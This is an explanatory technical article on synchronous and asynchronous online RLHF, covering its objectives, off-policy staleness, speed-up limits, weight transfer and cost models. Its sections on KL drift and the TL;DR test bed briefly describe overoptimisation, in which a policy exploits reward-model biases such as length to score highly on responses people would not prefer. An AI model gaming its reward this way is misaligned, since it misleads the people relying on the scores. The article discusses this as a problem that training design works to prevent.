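# Asynchronous and synchronous online RLHF: generation bottlenecks, training bottlenecks and KL drift

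## What are synchronous and asynchronous online RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, after its initial training on text, so that it produces responses people prefer. In online RLHF, the model generates responses to a batch of prompts, a second model scores them, and an optimiser changes the first model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then responds to the next batch, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

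Generating responses and training on them both take a lot of compute. A synchronous system does them in turn. An asynchronous system gives each phase its own GPUs (the processors that large models run on) and does both at the same time, which shortens the run. But the training GPUs change the weights while the other GPUs are still generating, so the model trains on responses from an older version of itself.

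In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the drawbacks of this trade-off when the training signal is human preference. At the time, all the published RLHF work they knew of was synchronous. By February 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) were describing asynchronous reinforcement learning, in *Stable Asynchrony*, as increasingly central to scaling up this stage of training. Their experiments, like most newer ones, used maths, reasoning and tool-use tasks instead of preferences.

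### The loop and its objective

RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses that people wrote. This produces a usable but unpolished model, from which the later stages of training start.

Next comes the reward model. People look at pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A copy of the fine-tuned model, altered to output a single number instead of text, then learns to predict those choices. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, training minimises

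$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

The last step is the online loop. Here the language model goes by the name of *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, with weights $\theta$. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays alongside it for comparison. Training looks for the policy that maximises

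$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big].$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference's. To estimate it, one samples responses from the policy and averages $\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and a response that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the average. *KL drift* is the growth of this divergence over a training run.

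Noukhovitch and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The first is overoptimisation. The reward model only approximates human judgement, which it learns from a limited set of comparisons, so a policy optimised hard enough against it will find responses that score well but that people would not prefer. The score becomes less reliable as the policy moves further from the text the reward model was trained on. The second reason is the "alignment tax", the loss of abilities that the model had before RLHF. Both problems get worse as the policy moves away from its starting point, so KL drift is undesirable even when the reward is still rising.

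The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalized relative to reward. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes much of the research on RLHF as a question of how to spend a "KL budget". It also notes that KL penalties have become less common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct, so no learned reward model is needed. Many such runs have no KL penalty. This matters when comparing old results with new ones, because a 2026 experiment on maths problems may report accuracy and stability but not KL drift.

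### PPO, RLOO and online DPO

Different methods can optimize the objective, and they vary in how they use a batch of scored responses to update the weights. Noukhovitch and colleagues compared several, mainly PPO, RLOO and online DPO.

**Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)** is the standard method. It estimates an *advantage* $A$ for each token (the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step), meaning how much better the outcome was than expected. The expectation comes from a further network, the value model, which trains alongside the policy. PPO then maximises

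$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the *behaviour policy*, the version of the model that generated the sample, and $\rho$ is the *importance weight*, which is 1 if the policy has not changed since generation. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a typical setting, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as when it was sampled. Clipping limits how far any single batch can move the policy.

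**REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)** does without the value model. It samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. With two responses, the setting in Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of the first is simply $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. The update raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its advantage:

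$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x), \qquad A_i = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r(x,y_j).$$

This formula doesn't include the behaviour policy, so it doesn't account for samples coming from older weights. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore added PPO's clipped importance weight and called the result Proximal RLOO. GRPO, a closely related method used in much recent work on reasoning, also compares responses within a group.

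**Online DPO** adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which was designed to learn from a fixed set of human comparisons without a reward model. The online version samples two fresh responses from the policy, lets the reward model rank them as better ($y_+$) and worse ($y_-$), and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right)\right].$$

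This loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with $\beta$ times a log-ratio in place of each score. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of the better response and halved that of the worse one, both relative to the reference. The bracket is then $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) \approx 0.14$, and the loss falls to 0.63 from 0.69, its value when the policy and reference agree. The loss already includes the reference policy, so online DPO needs no separate KL penalty. The reward model is used only to label one response as better, so the size of the reward gap doesn't affect the loss.

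The methods also differ in how many networks a run must hold. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert lists three for the general case (a policy, a reward model and a frozen reference model) and adds a value model for PPO.

### Online and on-policy

These two words are easy to run together, and asynchronous training only makes sense once they are apart.

*Online* training uses responses generated during the run, while *offline* training, such as the original form of DPO, uses a fixed dataset. Offline training takes little compute, but Noukhovitch and colleagues cite several comparisons in which it reached lower reward than online methods. A sample is *on-policy* if it comes from the exact weights being updated and *off-policy* if it comes from any others. Asynchronous RLHF is online but off-policy because it trains on responses generated during the run by recent,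 earlier versions of the model. A sample's *staleness* is the number of updates between the weights that generated it and the weights now being trained on it.

A synchronous schedule does not guarantee on-policy data. If a system generates four mini-batches at once and then updates the weights on each in turn, only the first update is on-policy, and by the fourth the data is three updates old. Taking several gradient steps on the same batch has a similar effect. Lambert says one to four steps per batch is common, and describes the usual policy-gradient algorithms as derived for on-policy data but used slightly off-policy.

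Conversely, *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a pipeline in which generation and training run concurrently, yet every sample is strictly on-policy. This requires the weights to stay fixed until all the responses for an update have arrived, so the overlap has to happen within a batch, with training starting on the first finished responses while the rest are still being generated.

Samples may not be perfectly on-policy even when the generation and training weights match. The generation and training software use different numerical routines and precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token under the same $\theta$. Lambert treats this as a second source of mismatch, separate from staleness, which an additional importance weight can correct. Strictly on-policy training of a large language model is therefore something of an ideal, and the practical question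 is how far a run can depart from it.

### Why generation and training use different software

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a 128-token response takes 128 sequential passes through the network. Fast generation depends on caching the intermediate results for earlier tokens, managing the cache's memory, and adding a new prompt to the batch as soon as a response finishes.

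Because the whole response is already available during training, a single forward pass computes the probabilities of all its tokens in parallel, and a single backward pass computes the gradients. Memory is the difficulty, because the GPUs must hold gradients, intermediate activations and the optimiser's running statistics as well as the weights. Training libraries therefore focus on splitting all this across devices.

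Separate communities of engineers have optimised generation and training, and a library built for one does the other badly. With a 7-billion-parameter model and responses of 128 tokens, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that the generation library vLLM generated text 12 times faster than Hugging Face's transformers, the most popular training library at the time. The gap widened with model size. In their maths experiments, which used a 1-billion-parameter model and responses of up to 512 tokens, generating a batch of 1,024 examples took about 60 seconds with transformers on four GPUs and about 11.5 seconds with vLLM on one, making vLLM roughly 20 times faster per GPU.

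Training and generation software can share the same GPUs and take turns running. NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner did this in 2024 by converting the model to the generation format on the fly. But the generation engine took up memory that training could have used, and the two libraries were hard to keep compatible. The maintainers took a month and a half to integrate a new version of the generation library, and the next version came out the same week they finished. Noukhovitch and colleagues take this as an argument for separate GPUs, where each library can run unmodified. Their argument depends on how much engineering effort sharing GPUs took in 2024, and better-integrated synchronous systems weaken it.

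A system with separate GPUs for generation and training is still synchronous if the two phases take turns. In that case, each set of GPUs sits idle while the other works. Asynchronous training avoids this idle time by running both phases at once.

### A schedule with a lag of one step

The idea comes from reinforcement learning on games and simulated robots. A3C (2016) ran many copies of an agent in parallel threads, each playing in its own copy of the environment and contributing gradients on its own schedule. IMPALA (2018) separated actors, which only collect experience, from learners, which only update the weights. Both gained speed by letting the data go slightly out of date.

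In IMPALA, how far the actors' weights fall behind the learner's depends on the hardware. *Cleanba* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2023) showed this with an implementation of IMPALA on Atari games, where the actors' weights changed 12 or 13 times during a 240-step episode. Slowing the learner by one second per update reduced this to about one change and visibly altered the learning curves, even though every hyperparameter stayed the same. The paper's remedy, also called Cleanba, keeps the actor and learner in step by having each pass its output to the other through a queue that holds one item. The sender waits when the queue is full, and the receiver waits when it is empty.

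Noukhovitch and colleagues chose this schedule for RLHF because it was the simplest and the closest to on-policy. The generator first produces batch 0 from the starting weights $\theta_0$. In each round after that, the trainer scores the previous batch and updates the weights on it, while the generator produces the next batch using the weights from the start of the round.

| Round | Update | Trains on | Staleness | Generated meanwhile |
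|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | none | batch 0, from $\theta_0$ |
| 1 | $\theta_0 \rightarrow \theta_1$ | batch 0, from $\theta_0$ | 0 | batch 1, from $\theta_0$ |
| 2 | $\theta_1 \rightarrow \theta_2$ | batch 1, from $\theta_0$ | 1 | batch 2, from $\theta_1$ |
| 3 | $\theta_2 \rightarrow \theta_3$ | batch 2, from $\theta_1$ | 1 | batch 3, from $\theta_2$ |

The first update is on-policy because the weights have not changed since $\theta_0$ generated batch 0. In round 2 the trainer starts from $\theta_1$, but $\theta_0$ generated batch 1. Every later update has the same staleness of exactly one. A synchronous run would generate batch 1 from $\theta_1$ and batch 2 from $\theta_2$, and would need six sequential phases to complete the same three updates, while the asynchronous run needs four.

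A round ends only when both generation and training have finished, but newer systems often drop that condition. In the fully asynchronous designs that *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) studies, generation and training each run at their own pace, and finished responses wait in a pool until the trainer takes them. A response can become stale while the model is still writing it, and more so while it waits in the pool. Staleness therefore varies from sample to sample, and some systems cap it. AReaL, for example, limits how far generation can run ahead of training. Results from the one-step schedule therefore describe mild asynchrony, whereas Huang, Zhang and colleagues test runs up to 128 steps off-policy.

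### The TL;DR test bed

Most of Noukhovitch and colleagues' controlled experiments use TL;DR, a task in which the model summarises Reddit posts. It is named after the label ("too long; didn't read") that Reddit users put before their own summaries. The task is small enough to run many times, and a bad summary is easier to recognise than a bad answer to an open question. The training recipe follows *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced OpenAI's earlier summarisation work with openly available models. The data contains 116,722 posts with human-written summaries for supervised fine-tuning, and 92,858 pairs of summaries labelled with human preferences for training the reward model.

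The policies are open language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Prompts are at most 512 tokens long and responses at most 128. Each run makes 256 updates with mini-batches of 512, or 131,072 samples in all.

To measure overoptimisation, the experimenters needed a ground truth separate from the reward model used in training. They used a larger reward model of 6.7 billion parameters from the earlier reproduction and called it the "gold" model. They replaced every human choice in the preference data with the gold model's label, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and then trained the policies against the smaller models. The *win rate* is the share of a policy's summaries that the gold model scored above the human-written ones. After fine-tuning and before any RLHF, the win rates were 25.4%, 26.8% and 35.2% for the three sizes.

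This makes the experiments cheap and repeatable, since the gold model can score any number of summaries and does so consistently. It also means that the win rate measures agreement with one particular network. If the gold model has biases, such as scoring longer summaries higher, a policy can exploit them to raise its win rate.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also measure drift indirectly, reporting the perplexity of the fine-tuned reference model on the policy's summaries (how unlikely the summaries are under the reference, on average) rather than the KL divergence. The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy between policy and reference, which equals the KL divergence plus the policy's own entropy (how varied its output is). RLHF tends to make a model's output less varied, which lowers the entropy term while the divergence rises, so the perplexity can understate how far the policy has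 moved.

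## How much time can overlap save?

The saving depends on how long it takes to generate a batch, $t_{\text{gen}}$, and how long it takes to score that batch and train on it, $t_{\text{train}}$. These two times limit how much time overlap can save, and real runs fall short of that limit by varying amounts.

### The limit for split placement

*Split placement* means that generation and training have separate GPUs. If the phases take turns, a step lasts as long as both together. If they overlap, it lasts as long as the longer one, plus any overhead $o$ that the overlap adds:

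$$T_{\text{sync}} = t_{\text{gen}} + t_{\text{train}}, \qquad T_{\text{async}} = \max(t_{\text{gen}},\, t_{\text{train}}) + o.$$

The *speed-up* is $T_{\text{sync}} / T_{\text{async}}$. Without overhead, it equals

$$1 + \frac{\min(t_{\text{gen}},\, t_{\text{train}})}{\max(t_{\text{gen}},\, t_{\text{train}})} \;\leq\; 2.$$

Overlapping generation and training can speed up a run by at most 2x, a limit reached only when the two phases take equally long. If one phase takes half as long as the other, the limit is 1.5x, and if it takes a tenth as long, the limit is 1.1x.

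Subtracting the two times gives the saving in seconds:

$$T_{\text{sync}} - T_{\text{async}} = \min(t_{\text{gen}},\, t_{\text{train}}) - o.$$

Overlapping generation and training saves the duration of the shorter phase, minus the overhead, at each step. Lengthening the longer phase therefore lowers the speed-up but doesn't change the number of minutes saved. If the overhead takes longer than the shorter phase, the asynchronous run is slower than the synchronous one.

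*Periodic Asynchrony* gives the same formula and limit. *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training system built at Meta, also models synchronous step time as a sum and asynchronous step time as a maximum.

The formula applies once a run is under way. The first batch has no training to overlap with, so if generation and training take equally long, $n$ updates take the time of $n+1$ phases instead of $2n$. The speed-up is therefore 1.5 for three updates and 1.99 for 233. A slow start can also noticeably lower the speed-up of a short run. *LoongSage* (2026), a framework for training AI agents, reached a speed-up of 1.35 over 100 steps, or 1.40 without the first step, although its synchronous baseline shared GPUs between the phases.

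The formula also assumes that every step takes the same time. Suppose training always takes 20 seconds while generation alternates between 10 and 30. Both phases average 20 seconds, so a synchronous step averages 40. But asynchronous steps alternate between 20 and 30 seconds, averaging 25, so the speed-up is 1.6 instead of 2. *StreamRL* (2025) identifies such fluctuations as a source of idle time that is hard to remove by moving GPUs from one phase to the other.

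### Three runs against the limit

Noukhovitch and colleagues ran two sets of experiments in which the synchronous baseline also used split placement, so the comparison isolates the effect of overlap. Their TL;DR runs are less suitable for measuring this effect because the synchronous version generated text with the slow training library on all four GPUs, so the speed-up also includes the gain from faster generation software.

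The first set used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths word problems, and Rho-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. One GPU generated answers and three trained the model with online DPO. Generating a batch took 12.2 seconds on average, checking the answers took 0.1 seconds, and the training step took 12.8 seconds. These add up to 25.1 seconds, and the measured synchronous step took 25.5 seconds.

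With perfect overlap, each step would have taken 12.9 seconds, the time for checking and training, a 1.98x speed-up. Each step of the asynchronous run actually took 15.1 seconds, a 1.69x speed-up. Over 512 steps, this cut the total time from 218 minutes to 129.

The faster, asynchronous run learned just as well as the synchronous one. The model solved 40.3% of the test problems before reinforcement learning, 52.2% after the synchronous run and 52.6% after the asynchronous run. The difference between the two runs is about five problems out of 1,319, too few to show that either was better.

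The second set trained a general-purpose chatbot from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. One H100 GPU generated responses of up to 1,024 tokens, and seven others trained the model. With online DPO, each step took 21 seconds of generation and 33 seconds of training. Over 233 steps, that adds up to about 209 minutes if the two run in sequence and 128 minutes if they overlap perfectly, so the largest possible speed-up was 1.64. The asynchronous run took 151 minutes, saving 15 of the possible 21 seconds per step. This was a speed-up of 1.38, and the final win rate was the same.

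Noukhovitch and colleagues then repeated the chatbot experiment with PPO. Online DPO took 213 minutes in total when run synchronously and 154 asynchronously, while PPO took 507 and 446. These totals are slightly higher than the estimates from step timings. Overlap saved 59 minutes for DPO, a speed-up of 1.38, and 61 minutes for PPO, a speed-up of only 1.14.

The subtraction formula explains this. Generation is the shorter phase under both losses, so overlap hides generation time, and both runs generate a similar amount of text. PPO spends much longer on training because it also trains a value model, which takes up memory and forces smaller batches. Noukhovitch and colleagues don't give phase timings for PPO, but if generation took the same 82 minutes in total as with DPO, everything else took about 425 minutes, and even perfect overlap would have produced a speed-up of only 1.19.

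The two savings are worth the same to someone paying by the GPU-hour, because an hour on eight H100s costs the same whichever loss is used. The speed-up matters more to someone deciding how many experiments fit into a month.

### What "faster" means

"38% faster" can mean that a run takes 38% less time or that it does 38% more work per hour. A speed-up of $S$ raises the rate by a fraction $S-1$ and cuts the time by a fraction $1 - 1/S$, so a speed-up of 1.5 means a 50% higher rate but only a third less time.

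Noukhovitch and colleagues use both meanings of "faster", sometimes for the same experiment. In the main text, they list 230 minutes for the synchronous 8B DPO run and 142 for the asynchronous one, and call the latter 38% faster, meaning that it took 38% less time. In the appendix, they list 213 and 154 minutes for what appear to be the same runs and again report a 38% gain, but this time 38% is the increase in rate.

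| Run | Minutes, synchronous | Minutes, asynchronous | Published gain | Higher rate | Less time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, online DPO | 218 | 129 | 68% | 69% | 41% | 1.69 |
| 8B, online DPO, main text | 230 | 142 | 38% | 62% | 38% | 1.62 |
| 8B, online DPO, appendix | 213 | 154 | 38% | 38% | 28% | 1.38 |
| 8B, PPO | 507 | 446 | 38% | 14% | 12% | 1.14 |

The appendix figures for DPO are more believable because they fit the separately reported step timings, in which an asynchronous step took 39 seconds. A speed-up of 1.62 would also nearly equal the limit of 1.64, leaving almost no room for the overhead that the same appendix explains.

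The 38% figure for PPO is wrong under either meaning, because the times listed for the two PPO runs give a gain of 12% or 14%. The figure comes from a plot caption worded much like the one for the DPO plot, so it may have carried over from there.

Other figures in the paper are ambiguous in the same way. Noukhovitch and colleagues describe their largest TL;DR run as 25% faster, which could mean a speed-up of 1.25 or 1.33. In the introduction they call a further optimised version about 250% faster, which would normally mean a speed-up of 3.5, but later they call it 2.5 times faster.

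### Where the overhead comes from

The asynchronous step took 2.2 seconds longer than the ideal on GSM8K and 6 seconds longer in the 8B DPO run. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest two causes but don't measure how much each contributes.

The first is Python's *global interpreter lock*. In standard Python, a thread (one of several sequences of instructions running within a program) must hold this lock to execute Python code, so only one thread can do so at a time. Noukhovitch and colleagues ran generation and training as two threads of the same program. Overlap still helped because the heavy computation happens in PyTorch operations that can run in parallel. But the threads have to take turns running the Python code that launches those operations, and a GPU may sit idle while its thread waits for the lock.

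This problem is older than RLHF and has known solutions. *TorchBeast* (2019), a platform for distributed reinforcement learning, treated the lock as a major influence on the design of such systems. One version of the platform used separate processes, each with its own interpreter and lock, and another moved work into C++ threads. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework from NVIDIA, also puts generation and training in separate processes.

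A version of Python without the lock now exists as well. *Mitigating GIL Bottlenecks in Edge AI Systems* (Mandal and Shende, 2026) measured about four times the throughput with it on small multi-core devices. The programs tested spent much of their time waiting for input and output, so the result is weak evidence about model training. Still, it's reasonable to treat this part of the overhead as specific to one implementation and avoidable with better engineering.

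The second cause is weight transfer. After each update, the trainer has to send the new weights to the generator, about 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' system, this transfer was blocking and could hold up training.

Their timings suggest that much of the lost time came from generation and training interfering with each other, and less from copying the weights. A synchronous run with split placement also has to transfer weights at every step, yet on GSM8K its total overhead was only 0.4 seconds, compared with 2.2 for the asynchronous run. In the 8B run, generation slowed from 21 to 26 seconds and training from 33 to 39 when they ran together. The evidence is not conclusive, because the synchronous phase timings may already include some of the copying.

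### Weight transfer in larger systems

With larger models, copying the weights can itself become slow. Wu and colleagues found that it took 4.32 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model and 111.65 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter one in OpenRLHF, an open-source RLHF library. Their own system took 0.04 and 1.15 seconds. *fabric-lib* (2025), a paper on communication between GPUs, reports that existing frameworks take tens to hundreds of seconds for trillion-parameter models.

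The difference comes mostly from how the frameworks send the weights. Many gather them on one training GPU and then broadcast them to the generators, so a single network card limits the transfer. In the faster systems, each training GPU sends its part of the model directly to the generation GPUs that need it, which uses all the network cards at once.

Slow transfers reduce the speed-up even when the synchronous run has to make them too. If both kinds of run stop for a transfer of length $w$ at every step, and there is no other overhead, the speed-up becomes

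$$\frac{t_{\text{gen}} + t_{\text{train}} + w}{\max(t_{\text{gen}},\, t_{\text{train}}) + w}.$$

Overlapping two 60-second phases would give a speed-up of 2 if transfers were instant, but only 1.35 if a transfer took 112 seconds. The overlap saves 60 seconds in both cases, but that is a smaller share of the longer step.

An asynchronous system can also avoid pausing generation during the weight transfer by continuing with the old weights until the new ones arrive. *Laminar* (2025) extends this approach by having the trainer pass its weights to a relay and resume training, while each generator fetches them from a relay when it is ready. The trainer stopped for only 0.64 seconds with a 32-billion-parameter model and 1.40 seconds with a 72-billion-parameter one. The generators switch to the new weights at different times, so at any given moment some are using older weights than others.

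*WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) reports a production workload in which GPUs still spent up to 27% of total time stalled on weight transfer. The paper identifies two trends that make the problem worse. Computing speed is growing faster than network speed between machines, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, have more weights to transfer relative to the computation they do.

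*When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an asynchronous run gains from faster weight transfer. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on GSM8K, with 16 GPUs for training and 16 for generation. All the generators still paused for each update. The researchers cut the time for a complete weight update, including stopping and restarting the generators, from about 7 seconds to 1.0–1.3 seconds, and the system processed 5.5–6.7% more tokens per second. This gain is worthwhile, but small compared with what overlap can save when generation and training take similar amounts of time.

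### Results near the limit and above it

Newer systems have come closer to a speed-up of 2 than Noukhovitch and colleagues did. *Periodic Asynchrony*, which overlaps the phases within a batch so that every sample stays on-policy, compares the throughput of synchronous and asynchronous versions of the same split system. The speed-up was 1.92 for an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with long answers, and 2.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it was 1.28 or 1.66, depending on the configuration. Unequal phases would produce such a drop, but the paper gives no phase timings to confirm that this was the cause.

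Hu and colleagues exceeded the limit, with a speed-up of 2.40. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 16 GPUs for 12,000 updates, which took 164.77 hours synchronously and 68.55 hours asynchronously. Halfway through, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was almost the same, at 48.91% for the synchronous run and 48.80% for the asynchronous one.

The speed-up can exceed 2 because the formula assumes that generating a batch takes equally long in both kinds of run, and generation can be faster in an asynchronous one. In a synchronous run, generation ends only when the slowest response is finished, and by then most of the generation GPUs' capacity may be idle. In Hu and colleagues' asynchronous system, the trainer builds its next batch from whichever groups of responses are ready, while the generators continue the slow groups and start new ones.

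Suppose training takes 20 seconds and generation takes 30, of which the last 10 go on a few very long responses. A synchronous step then takes 50 seconds. If the asynchronous system can fill those last 10 seconds with other work, it produces a batch every 20 seconds on average, a speed-up of 2.5. Overlap alone can give a speed-up of at most 2, so not waiting for slow responses must have contributed at least a factor of 1.2 to Hu and colleagues' result, provided the two runs otherwise used the hardware in the same way.

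Noukhovitch and colleagues' one-step schedule can't benefit from this, because each round waits for the whole batch. There would also be less to gain on many preference tasks. Jiang and colleagues note that training for chat quality or safety often involves short responses of similar length and fast reward models, so running synchronously wastes relatively little time. The 8B chatbot runs support this only in part. Generation took up roughly 16% of the synchronous PPO run, assuming it took as long as with DPO, but 39% of a synchronous DPO step.

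## What decides whether generation or training is the bottleneck?

A GPU spends most of generation moving data out of its memory and most of training doing arithmetic. A change to the run, such as allowing longer responses, can therefore lengthen one phase far more than the other. A few hardware figures are enough to roughly estimate how long each phase takes.

### A simple cost model

To add one token to every response in progress, a GPU reads all the model's weights from memory. It also reads each response's cached results for earlier tokens (the *KV cache*). Suppose the model has $P$ parameters of 2 bytes each, $n$ responses are in progress with an average length so far of $\ell$ tokens, and each token takes up $c$ bytes of cache. With a memory bandwidth of $M$ bytes per second, one decoding step takes about

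$$t_{\text{step}} \approx \frac{2P + c\,n\,\ell}{M}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $n$, because one read of the weights serves every response. A larger batch therefore adds little time at first. It starts to add more when the cache takes longer to read than the weights, when the cache fills the memory and new responses have to wait, or when the arithmetic (about 2 operations per parameter per token) takes longer than the reading.

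In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues deliberately started more responses than they needed, and the time per token stayed nearly the same as in rounds without the extra responses. *OPPO* (2025), a paper on speeding up PPO, reports GPU utilisation below 40% during generation. Both results fit a phase that spends most of its time waiting for memory.

Training handles all the tokens of a response in parallel, so one read of the weights serves thousands of tokens and arithmetic becomes the limit. The forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and the backward pass about 4. Training on $D$ tokens with $g$ GPUs, each managing $F$ operations per second, takes about

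$$t_{\text{update}} \approx \frac{6PD}{gF}.$$

Doubling the length of the responses doubles training time but more than doubles generation time, because generation then takes twice as many steps and the later steps read a longer cache.

### An 8B model on eight GPUs

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters is trained with a batch of 512 responses, using one H800 GPU for generation and seven for training. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the H800 as having 80 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and a peak of 989.5 trillion operations per second. The weights take up 16 GB, which leaves 64 GB for the cache. If the model is built like Llama 3.1 8B, each token adds about 131 kilobytes, so the cache has room for roughly 488,000 tokens.

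Suppose first that every response is 1,000 tokens long. Reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds per step. The cache grows from nothing to 67 GB and averages 34 GB, which adds another 10 milliseconds. A thousand steps take about 15 seconds. (The cache slightly overflows at the very end, so a few responses would have to pause, which the estimate ignores.)

For training, assume that the GPUs reach 40% of their peak. They also score the responses, and a reward model and a reference policy of the same size as the policy each add a forward pass, for a total of 10 operations per parameter per token instead of 6:

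$$\frac{10 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times 512{,}000}{7 \times 0.4 \times 989.5\times10^{12}} \approx 15 \text{ seconds}.$$

At 1,000 tokens, generation and training take about the same time. At 500 tokens, generation takes about 5 seconds and training 7, so training is the bottleneck.

A finished 16,000-token response needs 2.1 GB of cache. The GPU can work on about 61 responses at once if they are at different stages and average half their final length. Each step reads 80 GB and takes 24 milliseconds, but produces only 61 tokens.

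| | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the batch | 512,000 | 8.2 million |
| Responses in progress at once | about 512 | about 61 |
| Generation, one GPU | 15 s | 3,200 s |
| Scoring and training, seven GPUs | 15 s | 240 s |

Responses 16 times as long make training 16 times slower and generation more than 200 times slower. The training GPUs would sit idle for over 90% of each step.

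### What the model leaves out

The example optimistically assumes that generation uses the full memory bandwidth, so the real balance point is probably below 1,000 tokens. It also ignores prompts, assumes that all responses are equally long, and leaves out the arithmetic of attention, which adds about a quarter to training at 16,000 tokens. In *RPEG*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model that includes communication between GPUs, rearranging weights between phases, and the optimiser's memory traffic.

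These omissions can be large. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' 8B chatbot runs, which used the same one-to-seven split on similar GPUs, responses averaged about 290 tokens. Even for 512 responses of that length, the cost model predicts less than 10 seconds for each phase, but they measured 21 seconds for generation and 33 for training. The cost model is therefore better for estimating how the times grow than how long a particular system will take.

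It also fits agent tasks poorly. An agent that searches a codebase or plays a game receives new text at every turn, which the model has to process before it can reply. This step, called *prefill*, handles many tokens in parallel, so arithmetic speed limits it, as in training. Gao and colleagues compared two H800s with six H20s. The six H20s cost about the same in total as the two H800s, but have more bandwidth and less arithmetic throughput. On a game with many turns, the H800s took as little as 0.53 times as long as the H20s to generate a batch. On maths problems with few turns and long answers, the H20s took 0.49 to 0.79 times as long as the H800s.

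### What shifts the balance

*History Rhymes* (2025), which draws on experience of training large models, reports that responses tend to get longer as training advances. Longer responses take more time to generate, so a GPU split that balances generation and training early in a run may leave the training GPUs idle by the end.

The longest response in a batch can affect generation time more than the average length does. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes a run with a 7-billion-parameter model in which 99% of responses finished within 30 seconds, but the whole batch took 88. Extra GPUs would barely have shortened the last 58 seconds, because most of them would have been idle. In the worked example, a single 16,000-token response takes at least 76 seconds, because the GPU has to read the weights once for each token. NVIDIA (2026) points out that giving every GPU the same number of responses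 doesn't solve this either, because some GPUs can still have much more work than others.

Systems that start a new response whenever one finishes avoid much of the waste of waiting for a whole batch. Responses from the open reasoning model *Olmo 3* (2025) averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of about 32,000. Its developers calculated that waiting for each batch to finish would have wasted up to 54% of their generation compute.

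PPO's value network, by contrast, makes training more likely to be the bottleneck. If it is as large as the policy, it adds a forward pass and a full training pass, which raises the compute for scoring and training in the example from 10 operations per parameter per token to 18. At 1,000 tokens, that phase would take 27 seconds instead of 15.

Sampling more responses per prompt doesn't change the balance between generation and training much if the trainer uses them all, but it does if the run discards some. Olmo 3 discarded a prompt's responses whenever they all had the same reward, because GRPO-style methods learn nothing from such a group. The generators had to replace those responses, while the trainer's workload stayed the same.

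The reward can also take a long time to compute. A conventional reward model needs one forward pass, but others write out their reasoning, run tests or use tools. In the *RollPacker* measurements, scoring took 5% of the step time for maths answers that a rule could check and 13% for code that had to be run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that opens the documents a model produced and checks their calculations, which makes scoring an agent task too. The trainer can't use a response until the response has been scored, so a slow reward delays training just as slow generation does.

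Running the judge on separate GPUs can shorten the wait, but those GPUs may be idle most of the time. In one of Gao and colleagues' *RollArt* runs, four GPUs reserved for a 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 7.4% utilisation.

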